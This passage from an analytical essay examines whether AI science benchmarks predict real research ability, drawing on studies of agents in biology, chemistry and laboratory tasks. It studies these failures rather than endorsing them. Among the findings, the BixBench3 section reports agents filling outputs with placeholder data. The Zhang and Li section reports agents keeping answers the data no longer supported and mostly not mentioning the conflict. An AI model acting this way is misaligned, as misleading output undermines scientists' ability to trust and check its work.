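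The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise models for extended reasoning. The later group contains only four models, so this is at most a hint.

Zhu also tested more directly whether results carry over between benchmarks, by holding out each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work in turn and predicting the models' scores on it from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This is evidence that results do carry over. But Zhu first fitted the prediction formula to other models' scores on the held-out benchmark, and no such scores exist for a task that nobody has tested.

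### The same ranking at very different levels

Correlations have a further limit here, because they ignore the level of the scores. Imagine that four models take two tests, one made of biology exam questions and the other of requests to design an experiment that then has to work:

| Model | Exam questions answered correctly | Experiments that work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% |
| B | 70% | 20% |
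| C | 80% | 25% |
| D | 90% | 30% |

The exam and the design test rank the four models identically. Each additional ten points on the exam comes with five more on the design test, so the correlation is exactly 1 and a single factor explains all the variation. Yet model D scores 90% on the exam and 30% on the design test. Someone choosing among the models could safely rely on the exam, but a laboratory that ran D's designs unchecked would waste most of its experiments.

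We also can't conclude that D is a poor designer, because it would be better than experienced biologists if they scored 20% on the same requests. To judge whether a model is at expert level on the second test, we need both its score and experts' scores on that test, which the exam doesn't provide.

Real scores show a similar effect. Zhu describes related work on a price index built from benchmark results. Removing the benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

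### What the labels on benchmarks mean

If one ability drives most benchmark scores, readers may learn very little from the benchmarks' names. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured. Seventeen tested capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension or summarisation), and 39 concerned safety, in categories such as bias and refusal. They ran all the models themselves, on at most 1,000 items per benchmark.

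The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four no longer separated the best models from average ones, and four gave unreliable rankings because of their answer format. In bAbI, one of the second four, the instructions specified a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route. Any model that followed the instructions therefore got those questions wrong, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

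Desai and colleagues then asked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models alike, and whether they did so more than benchmarks with different labels. Capability benchmarks with the same label generally ranked the models alike, but only summarisation benchmarks gave rankings distinct from those under other labels. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks, for example, often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched one another. Among safety benchmarks, even those with the same label often disagreed, which may mean that a word like "bias" covers several different things.

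An analysis of individual answers gave much the same result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted two statistical models, one assuming a single ability behind both benchmarks and the other a separate ability for each. They then tested how well each model predicted which held-out answers were correct, measured by AUC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher prediction than an incorrect one. The model with separate abilities had an AUC that was higher by 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore improved predictions no more than separating one reasoning test from another.

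The method can detect a difference when one exists. Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones are distinct tendencies, and the gain was 0.062 for pairs of benchmarks in which one tested the first tendency and the other tested the second.

These results give broad claims some support, because a good score on one capability benchmark does seem to be informative about scores on others. They also suggest that a high score on a "biology" benchmark may be weak evidence of ability specific to biology. Kearns gives the example of a mathematics benchmark whose scores correlate no more closely with those of another mathematics benchmark than with those of a geography quiz. The model may well solve mathematical problems, but the scores give no reason to credit it with a separate mathematical ability. A developer who uses such correlations to argue that a model is broadly competent cannot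 also use them to show that it has a biologist's expertise.

Marking methods also account for some of the agreement between benchmarks. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label did. When they grouped tests only by whether a language model marked them, the label had no detectable effect. Two science benchmarks may therefore agree partly because both are marked by a language model using a rubric.

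The study's capability tests include medical and general exams but no laboratory research, and every task ends after one reply. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the general factor before comparing labels, which might have revealed a separate, specifically scientific ability. However, the pattern held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so it is unlikely to be specific to one generation of models.

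### Using a test before anyone has validated it

The review of 445 papers is again the broadest evidence for premise 4. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. This count is generous because it includes papers that only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts.

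Performance may carry over beyond a benchmark even where no study has shown that it does. Some science benchmarks have also tested for this, notably SDE, which compared models' answers with the same models' results on research projects.

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly reply that a test is useful long before anyone has fully validated it. GPQA recorded several years of rapid progress, and a set of protocol questions can show a developer where a model goes wrong even if nobody knows how the score relates to laboratory work. Kane's account of validity supports this reply, since a score may justify choosing one model over another without justifying a claim about expertise. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) uses its test in this limited way, presenting its scores as evidence of "observed performance" rather than of underlying competence.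 The reply is a good defence of building and using benchmarks, but it doesn't refute premise 4, which is about what the scores can prove.

Validation is also more practical for models than for people. Freiesleben points out that psychologists struggle to get the same participants to take many different tests, while researchers can run as many as they like on a language model. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns tests of common sense, distinguishes two kinds of validity. A benchmark has criterion validity if differences between models' scores match differences in some outcome that matters. It has incremental validity if it improves on the predictions of a general measure of capability. Correcting an answer key, as Alibaba did for Humanity's Last Exam, improves a test but doesn't establish either kind of validity.

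In biology, researchers could give a dozen models the same benchmark, have each design primers for the same set of genes, and count how many primer pairs work in the lab. They would then check whether the biology score predicted success better than an average of unrelated benchmarks did. This comparison is essential because, given the common factor, almost any difficult test would probably predict something. The main obstacle is the small number of models. With twelve models, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the true relation could be almost absent or very strong.

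### Rewriting "expert-level in biology"

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but they ask for more clarity where its makers move from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". The phrase "expert-level in biology" also needs narrowing, because it does not specify the tasks or the experts.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models working alone scored 49.2% on MBCT, a test of molecular biology, while experts scored 32.5%. On HPCT, which covers human pathogens, the models averaged 41.1% and the experts 31.0%. Neither test involves handling a sample, and the models missed about half of the marks on MBCT. The MBCT result would support the claim that language models working without human help outscored the experts who took the test, by 49.2% to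 32.5%, on molecular biology tasks done entirely on a computer.

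## Whether good answers predict good research

A laboratory that chooses a model by its benchmark scores relies on their predictive validity, meaning how well they predict the model's performance in research. This is easiest to test in computational research, where a model can finish a project in hours and software can check the result. Song and colleagues designed SDE, released in December 2025, partly to test predictive validity, and they evaluated models on whole projects as well as on questions.

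### How SDE connects questions to projects

Panels of experts in each field broke research projects down into SDE's 43 scenarios. One project, for example, is to find new ways of making artemisinin, a malaria drug. This involves predicting reaction products and working out structures from NMR spectra, so SDE has a set of questions on each task.

Song and colleagues then ran eight projects as loops of hypothesis, simulation and revision. In one, the search for a metal complex with a certain property, the model proposes candidates, software calculates the property for each, and the best ones go into the next prompt for the model to improve. The other seven projects concern proteins, gene editing, organic molecules, crystals, synthesis routes, equations hidden in data, and a physics problem about interacting magnetic spins.

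The models did worse on the SDE questions than their exam results would suggest. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, whereas the best SDE scores were 0.75 in materials (GPT-5), 0.71 in biology (Claude Opus 4.1), and 0.60 in both chemistry (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and physics (GPT-5). Song and colleagues see this gap as evidence that exam questions miss much of what discovery requires.

That may be true, but the gap is weak evidence for it, since a harder exam would also produce lower scores. Some SDE questions are nearly impossible for human experts without software, such as inferring a metal complex's spin state from its structure alone. A low score on these questions may be a poor predictor of performance in research where that software is available.

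The differences between scenarios are more useful. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis but 0.23 on working out structures from NMR data, a much wider gap than between any two fields. A project that needs both could stall on the second. The leading models also tended to fail on the same questions. Four models from four companies all made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. Using a second model to check the first is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

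### Two projects the questions did not predict

The best models scored highly on questions about retrosynthesis, reaction mechanisms and reaction products, but planned complete syntheses poorly. Their routes often contained impossible molecules or invalid reactions, and the models did not beat conventional route-planning software. GPT-4o, an older model without built-in reasoning, did best at this among the language models. GPT-5 wrote more invalid SMILES strings than GPT-4o when planning routes, although it handled SMILES well in isolation.

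The opposite happened with metal complexes. No model did well on questions about their oxidation states, spin states or redox potentials. But when asked to search 1.37 million complexes for the one with the highest polarisability (how easily an electric field distorts its electron cloud), GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found it within 100 suggestions. A hundred random picks would find it about once in 13,700 searches, though any method that learns from feedback should do far better.

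The structure of the two projects probably explains much of the difference. A synthesis route fails if any step fails, so a model that gets each step right 85% of the time would produce a sound six-step route only 38% of the time (0.85⁶), assuming that the errors are independent. A search with feedback can succeed even if most suggestions are bad. If only 5% of suggestions improve on the current best, the chance of at least one improvement in 100 tries is more than 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A question-and-answer score doesn't reflect this difference, so it can overstate how well a model will plan multi-step routes and understate how well it will do in a search with feedback. The metal-complex questions were also a poor guide because they asked about different properties from the one in the search.

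On the other projects, models' scores on the questions matched their project results more closely. Models that were good at algebra were also good at recovering equations from data, and clearly beat PySR, a standard program for that task. All the models were weak on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and most failed to beat a simple evolutionary algorithm on the magnetic-spin problem.

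The ranking of models was less stable. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly behind on the questions but came first or second in nearly every project where reasoning helped. Even within the metal-complex project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the highest polarisability fastest, while DeepSeek-R1 was better at exploring the trade-off between polarisability and a second property.

Eight projects, a handful of models and one search strategy show that a model can score well on questions and do poorly on projects, or the reverse, but they are too few to estimate how strongly question scores predict project results. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not share their specific weaknesses. Two benchmarks from mid-2026 test much newer models on realistic computational biology, and each covers a different half of the work.

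### Choosing an analysis: GeneBench-Pro

Li and Ho (2026), who work at OpenAI, test whether a model can decide how to analyse messy data in *GeneBench-Pro*. Its 129 problems extend an earlier set called GeneBench. The model gets a short prompt, several data files and a quantity to estimate, but no instructions on method. Each problem has 3 to 13 points where a plausible but wrong choice leads to a wrong answer.

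One problem concerns screening for carriers of a recessive disease, in which a child can be affected only if both parents carry a faulty copy of a gene. The model must estimate the chance that a person of African ancestry who tested negative is a carrier anyway. If *f* is the share of people who are carriers, *s* the share of carriers the test detects and *c* the share of non-carriers who correctly test negative, then

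remaining risk = *f*(1 − *s*) / (*f*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *f*)*c*)

Suppose that 10% of people are carriers and the test never gives a false positive. A negative result leaves a 1.1% risk of being a carrier if the test detects 90% of carriers, but 4.3% if it detects only 60%. In the problem's data, the test is worse at finding one kind of deletion in people of African ancestry, so a model that pools everyone will put their risk below the correct figure of 3.96%.

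The model must then calculate the risk of an affected pregnancy with a partner from a given list, which is the remaining risk times the partner's chance of being a carrier times one quarter. Only some of the partners have been tested, and they are not typical of the whole list. The right answer is 0.277%. A model that handles the ancestry problem correctly but estimates the partner's chance from only the tested partners gets no credit.

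Li and Ho simulated all the data. With real data, two competent analysts may make different choices and get different answers, so a fixed answer key would penalise one of them. Simulation let Li and Ho check that reasonable variations pass and plausible mistakes fail. It also made the tasks less realistic, since they did not try to reproduce the missing documentation and irregularities of real studies. Anthropic has raised a similar concern about simulated laboratories, saying it is unclear how closely performance in them tracks performance on real data. But it also gives an example of how conflicting findings from real data can make an answer key unreliable. One trial found no sign of a genetic effect reported in 2011, and a 2012 analysis of five groups of patients then concluded that the effect was real but smaller.

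In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems on an average attempt, and a more expensive Pro version solved 31.5%. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.2% of the problems at least half the time, but never solved 45.7% of them in up to ten attempts each.

In OpenAI's September table, the latest available, GPT-6 Astra scores 37.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is higher than it was in June, so the setup or the problems must have changed, and the fair measure of progress between the two models is the 4.8-point difference within the September table. Even that gain is uncertain, because with 129 problems the standard error of each score could be as high as four points. OpenAI wrote in June that the benchmark might be saturated by the end of the year, but the September scores were still far from saturation.

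Li and Ho write that models typically fail by noticing a problem but not acting on it. In one task, the model has to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six of the protein's fragments. The variant distorts the readings for two of the fragments. GPT-5.5 corrected for several technical faults and then averaged all six. GPT-5.6 Sol compared how each fragment's readings changed with the variant, found two that disagreed with the rest, and left them out.

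This account is based on selected pairs of runs and on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. One of the outside reviewers, Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, had a slightly different impression. He thought most of the agents failed on discrepancies in the data because they "aren't cautious enough about data issues".

Because one wrong choice spoils the answer, a model can make most decisions correctly and still have a low pass rate. The median problem has six decision points. If a model got each one right independently and with equal probability, a pass rate of 37.1% would correspond to getting about 85% of decisions right. The real figure will differ because the difficulty is not spread so evenly. Still, a scientist who checks the model's work at each stage could get much more from it than the pass rate suggests, though someone who wants only a final number could not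 rely on it. Reviewers estimated that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical problem, but how people would score is unknown.

### Carrying out an analysis: BixBench3

FutureHouse built the original BixBench in 2025 because tests such as LAB-Bench and ChemBench covered narrow tasks and left out the open-ended side of research. BixBench's own tasks were still fairly short data analyses. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) used entire studies as tasks. They work at Edison Scientific, which sells research agents.

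Each of BixBench3's 20 tasks comes from a published paper. The agent gets the raw data, averaging 67 gigabytes, with a research aim and a description of the methods to use. It must reproduce between 4 and 14 of the paper's data tables, such as a list of genes that are more active in diseased tissue. A program compares each table with the published one, and the table passes if the two are similar enough to support the same main biological conclusion. Koch and colleagues set that threshold with the help of experts. A model's score is the average share of tables that pass.

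Prescribing the methods makes the marking fair, because a valid alternative might otherwise fail just for looking different. It also means the benchmark does not test whether the agent can choose a good analysis, which GeneBench-Pro does test.

In August the 13 models scored between 0.00 and 0.48, with GPT-5.6 Sol first. Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), the benchmark's online leaderboard, now lists Gemini 4 Argon first at 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.515 (with another model answering when it refused), Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.502 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.492. The differences between these four scores are small for a test with 20 tasks.

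Many of the failures had little to do with biology. The worst runs often ended early, or the agent kept retrying a step that had already failed. Some agents could not get the software working or filled the output with placeholder data. Claude Opus 5 did well on most tasks but formatted some tables incorrectly in three, which lowered its score to 0.41. Using the wrong method was less common among the lowest-scoring runs, probably because those agents never got far enough to choose wrong settings. A second language model identified these faults, so the exact counts are less reliable than the scores.

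In the August tests, models scored much lower on tasks with more data, averaging 0.37 on those with less than 50 gigabytes and 0.10 on those with more than 100. The effect of the number of analysis steps is less clear. Tables made directly from raw data scored 0.30, those one step further on scored 0.44, and those at least two steps further on scored 0.24. If errors built up from step to step, the tables made directly from raw data should have scored highest. Tables one step further on may have scored higher because small differences in a table of raw counts disappear once the agent uses it to compare two groups of patients, but that is a guess.

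Comparing these results with other scores for the same two models shows how hard it is to predict one test from another:

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers hard multiple-choice questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific tasks as an agent | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GeneBench-Pro | Chooses and runs an analysis | 32.3% | 37.1% |
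| BixBench3 | Follows a prescribed analysis of real data | 48.0% | 49.2% |

GPT-6 Astra is hardly better on BixBench3, though anyone who saw only the second row would expect it to be far better at computational research. GPQA Diamond was already saturated, so it could not have predicted either result.

Some of the contrast may arise because a perfect score on BixBench3 is unachievable. The source papers contain errors, and their methods sections may leave out details that nobody could guess. If 30% of the tables were impossible to reproduce for these reasons, the top score of 0.523 would be about 75% of the highest achievable score. A team of bioinformaticians working from the same instructions could show how high a score is achievable.

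The gap between models also differs between the two biology benchmarks. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, scored 0.463 on BixBench3, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.480. In June's GeneBench-Pro results, it solved 4.6% of problems, compared with 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A laboratory that already knows which analysis it wants could reasonably choose GLM 5.2 because it is cheaper. If the laboratory wants the model to choose the analysis, relying on BixBench3 would lead it to badly underestimate the difference between the two models.

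### Evidence that agents gather and then ignore

All these tests score the final product. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026) examines how agents get there, using more than 25,000 runs in eight areas of chemistry, materials science and physics. In some areas the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while in others it has to form and test hypotheses. For example, it may have to identify the metal ions in a limited sample of an unknown solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates. This chemistry is simulated, but one set of tasks uses a real atomic force microscope.

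The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each with two kinds of agent software. The agents were nearly perfect on the more guided procedural tasks, but even the best combination of model and software scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the ion problem and the task of identifying molecules from spectra.

To study the reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a sample of runs as, for instance, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. Its labels agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time on 25 runs. They then searched the labelled runs for certain patterns:

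| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence and does not use it | 68% |
| The agent makes a claim and never tests it | 53% |
| The agent never changes a belief | 71% |
| The agent revises a belief because evidence refutes it | 26% |
| The agent uses several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents ignored evidence "at least once" in 68% of the 619 runs. If each run produced ten results and the agent had an 11% chance of overlooking each one, about 69% of runs would include at least one ignored result. A run could therefore count towards the 68% even if the agent used most of its evidence. The 26% figure also needs careful interpretation, because agents had no reason to revise their first idea in runs where nothing contradicted it.

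The link between these habits and failure is also less direct than the title suggests. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on procedural tasks, where they did best, and in 60% of runs on hypothesis-driven tasks, where they did worst. Ignoring a result probably does little harm when the next step doesn't depend on it, but it matters more when the agent is trying to tell silver from mercury. Ríos-García and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents reason in much the same way whatever the task requires, and that this reasoning is good enough only for procedures.

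In another experiment that supports their view, the researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run and let them continue. On some procedural tasks, one or two good steps were enough to improve the results. On hypothesis-driven tasks and in planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Agents were also unreliable across repeated runs. For ions and spectra, the chance that every run succeeded fell below 5% after four to six attempts. A success rate of about 50% per run would produce a similar drop, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%.

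The study also found that the agent software accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in results, against 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. This is not surprising, because the study compared three models of very different strength and two fairly simple kinds of software. More elaborate software might matter more. The newest of the three models dates from September 2025, so applying the study's rates to the models of late 2026 would require a new test.

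### Right answers without the data

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, used newer models. They changed the data and checked whether an agent's answer changed, rather than reading what the agent wrote about its reasoning.

They worked mainly with 18 questions about single-cell data from a benchmark called BAISBench, and made edited copies of each dataset. In one version, they shuffled the cells and changed names without affecting the evidence. In another, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in a third they reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They confirmed, using a statistic chosen in advance, that each edit had the intended effect.

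Agents running three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data, so most of the score could be earned without analyzing the data.

In one question, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent found that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave the answer full marks.

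Zhang and Li propose a stricter measure, evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit for an answer only if it answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is removed, and switches to the newly supported option when the evidence is reversed. The Claude agents scored 41% on this measure. When the evidence was reversed, they switched to the newly supported option in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%.

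A further experiment suggests that the agents could analyse the data but often relied on what they already knew when they recognised the genes. Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the ten questions about genes with a meaningless code. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, near chance, while accuracy with the data hardly changed. The share of runs in which the agent followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

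Accuracy and grounding also ranked the models differently. Sonnet 5 had an accuracy of 100% but an evidence-grounded accuracy of 31%, while the weaker Haiku 4.5 scored 87% and 56%. With so few agents, the reversal could be due to chance, and part of Haiku's lead in grounding came from changing its answer without reporting that anything was missing. Using a language model to grade the agents' work did not solve the problem, because the grader had the original answer key and nearly always rated a run that kept the old answer above one that followed the new evidence.

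Zhang and Li's study is small. Only 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions could be settled from the supplied data with a simple statistic, and they dropped four of those because the data did not support the official answer, leaving 18. The multiple-choice format also exaggerates how much agents rely on prior knowledge, because an agent that has to choose an answer may fall back on what it already knows. Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit Claude agents earned when the evidence was missing, without reducing their accuracy on the intact data.

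### Does the route matter if the result is right?

A defender of these agents can reply that scientists judge ideas by their results. Philosophers have long distinguished how someone comes up with an idea from how they justify it, and a hypothesis can come from a hunch. Outside companies tested whether Anthropic's protein designs bound their targets, and Claude's reasons for the designs did not affect the results. Similarly, the models in SDE could not answer basic questions about metal complexes, but the software confirmed that they had found the best one.

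The reply is convincing wherever it is easy to check a result independently. It is weaker when the model's analysis is itself the check, as when researchers use a model to judge whether their new data support a treatment. Kevin Jablonka, who co-led the April study, told Science News that scientists usually need to trust the process before they can trust a result. His colleague N. M. Anoop Krishnan thinks current systems are best suited to well-defined tasks.

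A second reply applies to Zhang and Li's experiment in particular. Scientists should not abandon well-established biology because of one strange dataset. Suppose the odds that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells are 1,000 to 1 in favour before anyone looks at the data, and the new data are 20 times more likely if it does not mark them. The odds afterwards are still 50 to 1 in favour, and a sensible analyst would suspect swapped labels. By this standard, some of the answers that Zhang and Li count as ungrounded were reasonable.

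But a sensible analyst would also mention the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the old answer did not. The strangeness of the reversed data also doesn't fully explain the result. When the data looked biologically ordinary, for example showing a shift in the proportions of two cell types, agents followed them only slightly more often, in 67% of runs.

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. If 95 of 100 datasets agree with the textbooks, an agent that always repeats the textbook would be right 95% of the time but miss every new finding. That might be acceptable for routine annotation of cells, but in exploratory research the five exceptions may be the reason for doing the work. Truly unfamiliar questions could be less of a problem, as the runs with hidden gene names suggest, because the model's training does not strongly favor one answer. A laboratory could apply the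 same method to its own data by running the agent once with real names and once with codes, then looking closely wherever the two answers differ.

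## Reading laboratory results and choosing experiments

Laboratory evidence is rarely as clean as data prepared for a test. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI argued that everyday wet-lab work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from published figures may miss. Researchers choose their clearest images for a paper and leave out the blurred ones.

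Laboratory work requires more than written knowledge. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal points out that a textbook explains how CRISPR works but is little help when the cells die after treatment. Singhal is a co-founder of Benchling, the laboratory software company whose users' notebooks supplied the cloning tasks described earlier. The cells may have died because of something nobody wrote down, such as how long they sat on ice. The researcher then has to choose what to try next, and a poor choice can waste days of growing cells and use up the last of a sample. Hands-on skill matters too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) discusses this "tacit knowledge" in connection with a laboratory trial of novices, but most of the tests below involve only judgement.

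### Reading one gel

Suppose a biologist has tried to insert a 900-letter gene into a plasmid, put the resulting plasmids into bacteria and grown colonies on a plate. Some colonies carry the gene and others carry an empty plasmid. To tell them apart, she takes a little of each colony and runs a PCR with primers on either side of the insertion site. An empty plasmid gives a product of 300 letters, and a plasmid with the gene gives one of 1,200. She runs the products through a gel alongside fragments of known length and photographs the bands. Shorter DNA travels further through the gel.

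| Lane | What the photograph shows | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Colony 1 | Strong band at 1,200 | The gene is there |
| Colony 2 | Strong band at 300 | Empty plasmid |
| Colony 3 | Bands at 300 and 1,200 | Two colonies grew into each other |
| Colony 4 | No band | The PCR failed, so the plasmid could be either kind |
| Colony 5 | Faint band at 1,200 | The gene is there, or the reaction was contaminated |
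| Control without bacteria | Faint band at 1,200 | Contamination |

The control lane should be blank, but it has a faint band, which means that DNA of the right size has contaminated the reagents. Colony 5's faint band is therefore almost worthless as evidence. Colony 1's band is much stronger than the control's and is probably genuine.

The interpretation of colony 4's blank lane depends on where the primers bind, which the photograph does not show. If the biologist had placed one primer inside the gene, an empty plasmid would give no band, so the blank lane might mean an empty plasmid rather than a failed reaction.

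She can't tell from the gel whether the gene went in backwards or contains a wrong DNA letter. She then has to decide whether to send colony 1 for sequencing, which is cheap and takes a day or so, or first repeat the PCR with fresh reagents. If she does neither and uses colony 1 in the next experiment, an undetected fault could waste weeks.

### BioBasicsBench and LabOPBench: everyday evidence

*AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article by DeepTech深科技 on AI in the laboratory, describes a mistake GPT-6 Astra made on a task of this kind in BioBasicsBench. The model distinguished the two band patterns but matched them to the wrong experimental identities, and so chose the wrong colony. Its error was in connecting the bands to the design of the experiment, not in seeing them.

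OpenAI and Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes, drew the tasks from real experiments. The model has to read gel images, colony plates, microscope pictures and instrument readings, notice errors, and judge whether the evidence is sufficient for a conclusion. With the "xhigh" setting, which allows more reasoning on each task, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%. That gap is too large to be sampling error, even with only 100 tasks. OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not make the model's laboratory judgement reliable, and names reading images, checking controls and using experimental context as areas for improvement.

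How serious an error is depends on what the scientist needs. In another task, which was to count colonies, GPT-6 Astra missed some and counted some empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. The errors partly cancelled out. If there were 100 colonies and the model missed 10, it would have had to count 22 empty spots to reach 112. An error of 12% is tolerable for estimating how many live bacteria a sample contained, because repeat platings of the same sample would vary by about 10% around a count of 100. The 22 empty spots would be a much bigger problem for a robot that picks colonies from the model's list of positions.

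*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of the same kind and includes scores for people. Its 756 questions cover organic synthesis and materials science, and 22 contributors with laboratory experience wrote them from original laboratory records. The model gets a photograph, spectrum or other evidence with some context, and must explain what has happened or say what to do. Two language models mark each answer from 0 to 3 against a rubric. Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. They did worst on questions about the steps after a reaction, where the correct interpretation of a sample often depends on what the chemist did to it earlier.

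On 100 of the synthesis questions, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five participants with PhD-level training averaged 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, which looks low as a percentage but is close to the trained chemists' average. Five people are a small sample, though, and chemists in other specialities might do better or worse. When Li and colleagues swapped in images from other questions, the models' average fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models could therefore get about half of their original score without the right image, presumably by using the written context and general knowledge of chemistry.

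GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers and were also among the eight models tested. Experts checked the marks only for Claude's answers, where their own marks were close to the models' on average. The check therefore could not show whether either model marked its own answers too generously.

### MedChemBench: choosing compounds

Medicinal chemists have to choose their next step carefully, because each new compound may take weeks to make. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* presents MedChemBench as a test of reading molecular structures, interpreting results and choosing which compounds to test next. Its questions come from 117 papers and patents. Most describe a point in a real project and give the model the biological target, the team's aim, the compounds made so far and some of the results.

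A breakdown of the marking appears in IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report. Points are available for four things:

- assembling a molecule correctly from the parts in the question
- explaining a choice from the evidence supplied
- ranking compounds or selecting one
- predicting properties, which are marked against the values in the source

GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the points, far below the 84.5% already reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. But Astra earned 95.4% of the points for molecular structure and only about half of those for choosing compounds and for predicting numerical properties. If it did about as well on explanations as on structures, the two weak parts make up roughly a quarter of the points (0.76 × 95.4% + 0.24 × 50% = 84.5%), so the total mostly reflects its work on structures and explanations. For a chemist who wants advice on what to make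 next, the score for choosing compounds is more relevant. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many compounds the model had to choose from, since random guessing between two would earn about half the points.

One structure question shows how much the models have improved. It required joining a central structure to two side groups while keeping an 18-atom ring. GPT-6 Astra got it right in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, building a 15-atom ring, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna also failed every time, leaving the molecule in two unconnected pieces. A chemist can catch either mistake by counting atoms.

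Errors in prediction are harder to catch. One question concerns three related compounds that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research. The model must predict how strongly each compound blocks the protein inside cells, how easily it crosses a cell barrier and how fast liver enzymes break it down. In the experiments, whose results were withheld from the model, compound 23 worked at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed the barrier more easily and broke down more slowly. Laboratory measurements can be used to check the predictions, but the choice of compound also depends on the project's purpose. A team designing a pill might prefer compound 24, while a team that only wants to study the effects of blocking PRMT5 in cultured cells might prefer compound 23.

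According to IT之家, OpenAI cautions that the results do not show that a model can find new drugs or improve laboratory decisions. OpenAI also notes that the models may have seen the published sources in training and that each answer is a single attempt without tools or feedback. Memory does not seem to have helped much with the numerical predictions, because a model that remembered the correct values from the papers and patents should have earned far more than half the points.

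### onepot-Bench 0: will the reaction work?

Testing models on unpublished results removes the worry that they are recalling published answers. Onepot AI, a company that is building an automated laboratory for making small molecules, has many such results. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested 13 models in August on basic questions about molecules and on reactions from the company's own laboratory. The benchmark also measures which syntheses the models refuse to help with.

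The basic part has 800 questions. Each gives the model a molecule as a SMILES string and asks for one property, such as its weight or number of rings, which the model must work out without tools. Most of the reference answers come from a standard chemistry program. Claude Opus 5 averaged 95.9% at high effort, and Claude Fable 5 reached 96.4% with Opus 5 answering the questions that Fable refused. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 48.8%.

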